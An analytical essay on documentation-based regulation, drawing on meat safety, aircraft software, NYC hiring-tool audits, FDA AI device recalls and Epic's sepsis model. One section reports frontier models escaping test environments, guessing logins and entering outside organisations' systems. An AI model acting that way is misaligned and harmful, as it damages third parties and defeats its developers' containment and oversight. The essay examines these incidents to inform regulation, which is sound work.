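A regulator that wants cleaner air can require a particular filter on every chimney, or it can limit soot and let each factory decide how to meet the limit. It can also require factories to identify hazards, plan how to control them, keep records and correct mistakes. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call this last approach management-based regulation.

Requiring a particular technology works best when companies are alike and their methods rarely change. Setting a limit works when the regulator can measure the result cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for requiring plans is strongest when neither condition holds, because companies then know much more than the regulator about what could go wrong.

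Frontier AI fits that description well. Models change within months, and nobody can measure the rate of catastrophes that haven't happened. The chest-scan tool fits it less well. Hospitals eventually learn which patients were ill, so a regulator could set a minimum sensitivity.

The meat plants also fit this pattern. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to identify each step where they could control contamination, choose their own limit for that step, monitor it and record the results.

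Salmonella in the government's samples then fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. There was no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But when officials reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, they found significant violations in 44, usually because the plant hadn't analysed its hazards fully. Either incomplete planning still helps, or something else reduced the Salmonella. (The 47 were less than 1% of plants and may not have been typical.)

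Government inspectors were present at every plant, but they could generally judge only whether staff followed the plant's plan, not whether the plan was good. The two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all their plants' plans. An AI regulator with a few dozen staff faces the same problem, and the models will change before it finishes its review.

Coglianese and Lazer also point out that these rules depend most on a company writing down the hazards that only its own experts would notice. The company has an incentive to leave those hazards out because their omission is the least likely to be noticed.

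### Aircraft software

Aviation is the strongest precedent for relying on documents. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. If a software failure could cause a catastrophic accident, developers must link every system requirement to more detailed software requirements, then to the code and the tests. They must also trace every piece of code back to a requirement, and any code without one counts as a fault even if it works.

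The evidence has to pass review by someone other than the person who produced it, and it has to demonstrate the property in question. If a company moves a software tool used in certification to a new setting, it has to show that the new setting is equivalent to the old one or qualify the tool again.

Neural networks break this chain because their behaviour comes from training data and millions of learned numbers. No line of code in the scan tool corresponds to the requirement "flag at least 95% of ill patients", so an inspector can trace the requirement to a test result but not to the part of the model that satisfies it. Zietsman quotes a European aviation study that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

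Zietsman proposes applying aviation's discipline to the documents that govern AI systems, such as an agent's standing instructions, and promotes his own scheme for grading them. Clear instructions with an expiry date are probably better than vague ones without one, but an agent can still fail to follow them.

Aviation also has regulators who can ground aircraft, independent accident investigators, backup hardware and trained pilots. Zietsman gives no accident figures, and a good safety record would reflect these safeguards as well as the documentation.

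Traceability can't fix a bad requirement, either. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software, working as its requirements specified, repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor.

### Audit as ritual, compliance as symbol

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made the best-known argument against trusting this kind of evidence in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors often can't observe the quality of an organisation's work, so they check its system of controls, which leaves records. The organisation then makes itself easier to audit, which reassures everyone but may not improve the work.

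In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman examines how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but were vague about what employers had to do. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, some of which helped employees while others were mostly symbolic. Edelman argues that judges came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped write the standard that courts applied to them. Frontier developers could do the same if regulators start to treat a published safety framework as proof of safe development.

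Both accounts predict good documentation but unchanged results. The Salmonella figures are some evidence that this isn't inevitable. When a system fails despite good documentation, inspections and fines can help if the company broke the rules. If it followed them, stricter enforcement will mostly produce more of the same documents, and the rule itself has to change.

### New York's hiring audits

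Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences in results by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply.

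For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. These low numbers may not mean that employers widely disobeyed the law. It covers a tool only if the tool's output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them be covered.

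An employer may have published no audit because it doesn't use such a tool, considers itself exempt, is waiting for an auditor, or got a bad result and kept it private. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count only the employers who comply.

Employers have a reason not to publish their audits. The fine for a single violation that continues all year is at most $547,500, while a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit might help the plaintiff win. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because the tools are fair or because employers with worse results didn't publish them.

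In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 published audits they could find up to November 2024. Many lacked demographic data, pooled results in ways that readers couldn't separate, or used test data instead of data from real applicants.

Missing data can reverse an audit's conclusion. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 42 women advance. Women then advance at 0.84 times the rate of men. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and 15 of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the ratio drops to 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the tools could fall below the 0.8 threshold once they allowed for applicants with missing data. An audit can therefore comply with the law without establishing whether the tool disadvantages women.

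Enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's enforcement agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

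The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Few people would have called anyway, since applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which should reduce the failures to comply but won't make the audits more informative. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

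### Clinical evidence and recalls

Recalls give a rough idea of how often authorised medical devices turn out to be faulty. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, some several times. There were 182 recalls in total, and 109 of them concerned diagnostic or measurement errors.

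About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

A later study makes the link look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43.

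| Device | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about one | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Before adjustment, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical combined device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no study and 3.7% if it had one. The intervals around those estimates overlap so much that there may be no difference.

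The last two rows suggest one reason. Hardware can overheat or break for reasons unrelated to AI, and the 2025 study didn't adjust for whether a device included hardware. Its figure of 2.8 may therefore partly reflect the kind of product.

A recall also depends on someone noticing a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the 2025 study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too early. The gap could also arise because their products have more users, who find more faults.

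Few studies measure what happens to patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and 28 of those trials measured accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Three trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

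The search could have missed trials that the FDA's public summaries don't mention. The researchers also accept that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that oversight was poor, since the FDA has information it doesn't publish. But hospitals can't use that information when deciding what to buy.

Most of these gaps exist even though the companies complied with the rules. The 510(k) route doesn't require makers to test a device prospectively on people, so a company could properly obtain clearance without such a trial and then recall the product six months later.

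### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, released a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. This figure is the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, and random scores would get 0.5.

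Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and got 0.63. At the alert level they studied, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

*Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's figures for several of its models with the results of outside studies.

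| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

Outside studies largely confirmed Epic's figures for deterioration and intensive care, so a vendor's own figures aren't always too high. Some of the gaps between Epic's figures and outside results also reflect which patients were studied. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only cancer patients, and the result in the third, which covered older adults generally, was 0.82. For sepsis, results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

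Nothing in these studies suggests that Epic misreported its results. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions other possible causes, including the original model's use of antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that uses those orders can score well without warning the doctor any earlier.

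Epic released a second version in 2022. In the 2026 study, which covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, this version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at all four. Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were much closer to what outsiders found than they had been for the first version. The critical studies probably added to the pressure on Epic, but the Michigan study didn't start the redesign. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that work began in February 2021, four months before that study appeared.

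The new version still raises many false alarms. With the alert level set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The 60% is also a favorable figure because, on Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if there was no blood count yet, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as misses, the model caught about 42% there.

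Better evidence doesn't automatically reach patients, either. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

### When models reached outside systems during tests

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during internal testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's got out of misconfigured tests. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google's Gemini found information online, guessed login details and entered three companies' systems, apparently treating them as part of the exercise.

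All three developers had published safety frameworks, but the versions that Charnock and colleagues quote committed them to little outside evaluation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would use it "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". A company could meet such a commitment by letting outsiders send questions to a model before release, which is how most outside evaluations worked. The commitments did not require outsiders to examine the test environments or the monitoring, where the failures happened.

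The companies may well have complied with their frameworks on this point. A rule about which safeguards a model needs at each level of ability also doesn't catch a test that someone has accidentally connected to the internet.

OpenAI seems to have broken a reporting rule in the AI Act. In May its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file the required report on this. The Commission says the Act's duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Lawyers who doubt that the Act covers unreleased models might dispute the breach, but OpenAI had also promised to report serious incidents when it signed the Code of Practice.

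The companies' records were more useful after the incidents than their frameworks had been beforehand. Because Anthropic had kept its transcripts, it could search them again and find a break-in it had overlooked for seven months. Records also made it possible for METR and Redwood Research to reconstruct much of what OpenAI's agents had done, and for the AI Office to ask both companies specific questions.

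Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing restrictions can simply say it has shut the model down and is using another. He wants regulators to say what measures they could require, such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. That would be a technology rule of the kind Coglianese and Lazer consider unsuitable for varied, fast-changing industries. But regulators don't have to treat every part of an industry the same way. Although developers' models differ greatly, all developers need to keep hacking tests off the open internet.

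### When documentation duties help

Other management-based rules have preceded improvements. Massachusetts makes heavy users of toxic chemicals write plans for using less, but doesn't make them carry the plans out. The state reported that use fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and credited the law with at least part of the fall. Planning may have shown companies where they could save money. But several nearby states without such a law also cut toxic emissions by more than the national average.

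Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. American regulators only began requiring plans for preventing chemical accidents in 1992, halfway through that period.

The randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat is much stronger evidence, because factories cut their emissions when their auditors had reason to tell the truth. Someone other than the company measured the pollution in Gujarat and the bacteria in the American meat plants. A regulator could similarly have independent radiologists reread a random sample of scans to check the scan tool. For frontier developers, it could send people to try to break out of the test environments.

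Documents also let outsiders find faults that the responsible agency has missed. The Comptroller could identify 17 potential problems in New York only because employers had to publish their audits. But some employers or auditors erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, so Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive.

Records can also help injured people in court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face.

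Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that manufacturers can defend themselves by arguing that a product left their control against their will. He asked whether it should be enough for an AI developer to say it didn't want a model to escape, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent that. Dated records of how the developer isolated and monitored its models would help with such an examination.

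The same records could cause the developer to lose its case, so its lawyers have a reason to advise writing less down. Employers in New York already have a similar reason not to publish an audit with bad results. A company could also strengthen its defence by not looking for faults, so lawmakers who want liability to improve safety also need to specify which tests companies must run and which records they must keep.
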